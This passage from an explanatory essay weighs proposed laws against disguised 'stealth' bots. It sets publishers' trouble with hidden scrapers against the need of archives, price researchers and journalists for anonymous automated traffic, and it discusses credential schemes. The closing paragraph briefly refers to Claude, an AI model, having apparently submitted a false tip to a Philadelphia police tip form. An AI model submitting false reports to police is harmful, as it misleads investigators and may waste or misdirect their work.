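Publishers are the clearest beneficiaries. A publisher that receives millions of automated requests may be unable to tell whether they come from search engines, AI companies or firms that resell data. Brown cites Sara Guaglione's reporting in *Digiday* on how operators hide their bots behind ordinary browser names and home internet addresses. This makes it hard for publishers to manage their traffic or find out who is taking their articles and why. Badly configured or malicious bots can also slow a website or knock it offline, a problem that even the digital rights group EFF, which opposes the federal bill, calls increasingly common.

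The bills also cover people who send bots without running them. Under the federal bill, a company must not deploy a stealth bot or "cause" one to be deployed, so it could not escape responsibility by hiring a contractor. Someone who directs a bot and someone who deploys it could both be responsible. This avoids the question that decided the Comet case, where the judges had to identify a single visitor.

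### Reasons to let some bots stay anonymous

In *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn't Target Bad Bots* (Daly and Noble 2026), the EFF objects to a bill that would make bots in general identify themselves. It points out that people depend on automated crawlers to search and archive the web, and argues that the bill would miss the bots that cause trouble and hurt everyone else. This could happen because a bot that identifies itself is easy to block, so a website could shut out an archive that obeys the law while a scraper that ignores it keeps getting in.

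One reply is that the law would at least let websites and prosecutors act against a scraper once they caught it. But scrapers are hard to catch, because the disclosure is a line of text that anyone can fake. Signed requests would let websites check honest bots' claims and treat unsigned automated traffic with more suspicion. That would also burden people with unusual browsers, whom websites already mistake for bots, and small developers whose signatures nobody recognizes yet.

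Some bots work only if they are anonymous. Brown describes a researcher who sends requests from different places to see whether a company charges some customers more. If every request named the researcher and the purpose of the study, the company could show the researcher its best prices. Journalists investigating a company, security researchers and lawyers collecting evidence may need anonymity for similar reasons. Re:Create, an advocacy group, argues that the federal bill would put such reporting at risk.

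The ban on burdensome bots may not affect much of this work, since a few hundred price checks barely affect a large store. But "commercial operation" is vague, and a store could argue that secret price checks burden its business. The ban on disguise is more restrictive. A journalist who used an AI agent to pose as an ordinary shopper might violate it even with very little traffic, because the purpose was concealment. Lawmakers could exempt journalists and researchers, but websites would then have to decide who counts as one.

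A better compromise would hold people accountable for their agents without naming them publicly. An agent could carry a credential showing that a trusted issuer knows who is behind it, and the issuer would reveal the name only under a court order. Car license plates work similarly, since other drivers can note the number but can't look up the owner. The price researcher could then stay anonymous to the store, but the credential would still reveal that the visitor was an agent, which may be enough to spoil the study. A government trying to find a journalist's sources could also pressure the issuer.

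The police tip form raises the same conflict for people. Someone who saw a killing might come forward only if nobody can trace the tip, so the police cannot sensibly demand a name. If the form had required a personhood credential, witnesses could have proved that they were people while staying anonymous, and Claude could not have submitted a tip unless somebody had lent it a credential. But some witnesses would not have had one, and others would not have believed that a government-issued credential was untraceable. The requirement would have kept out an occasional false tip from an AI, but Philadelphia might have lost true ones from frightened people.
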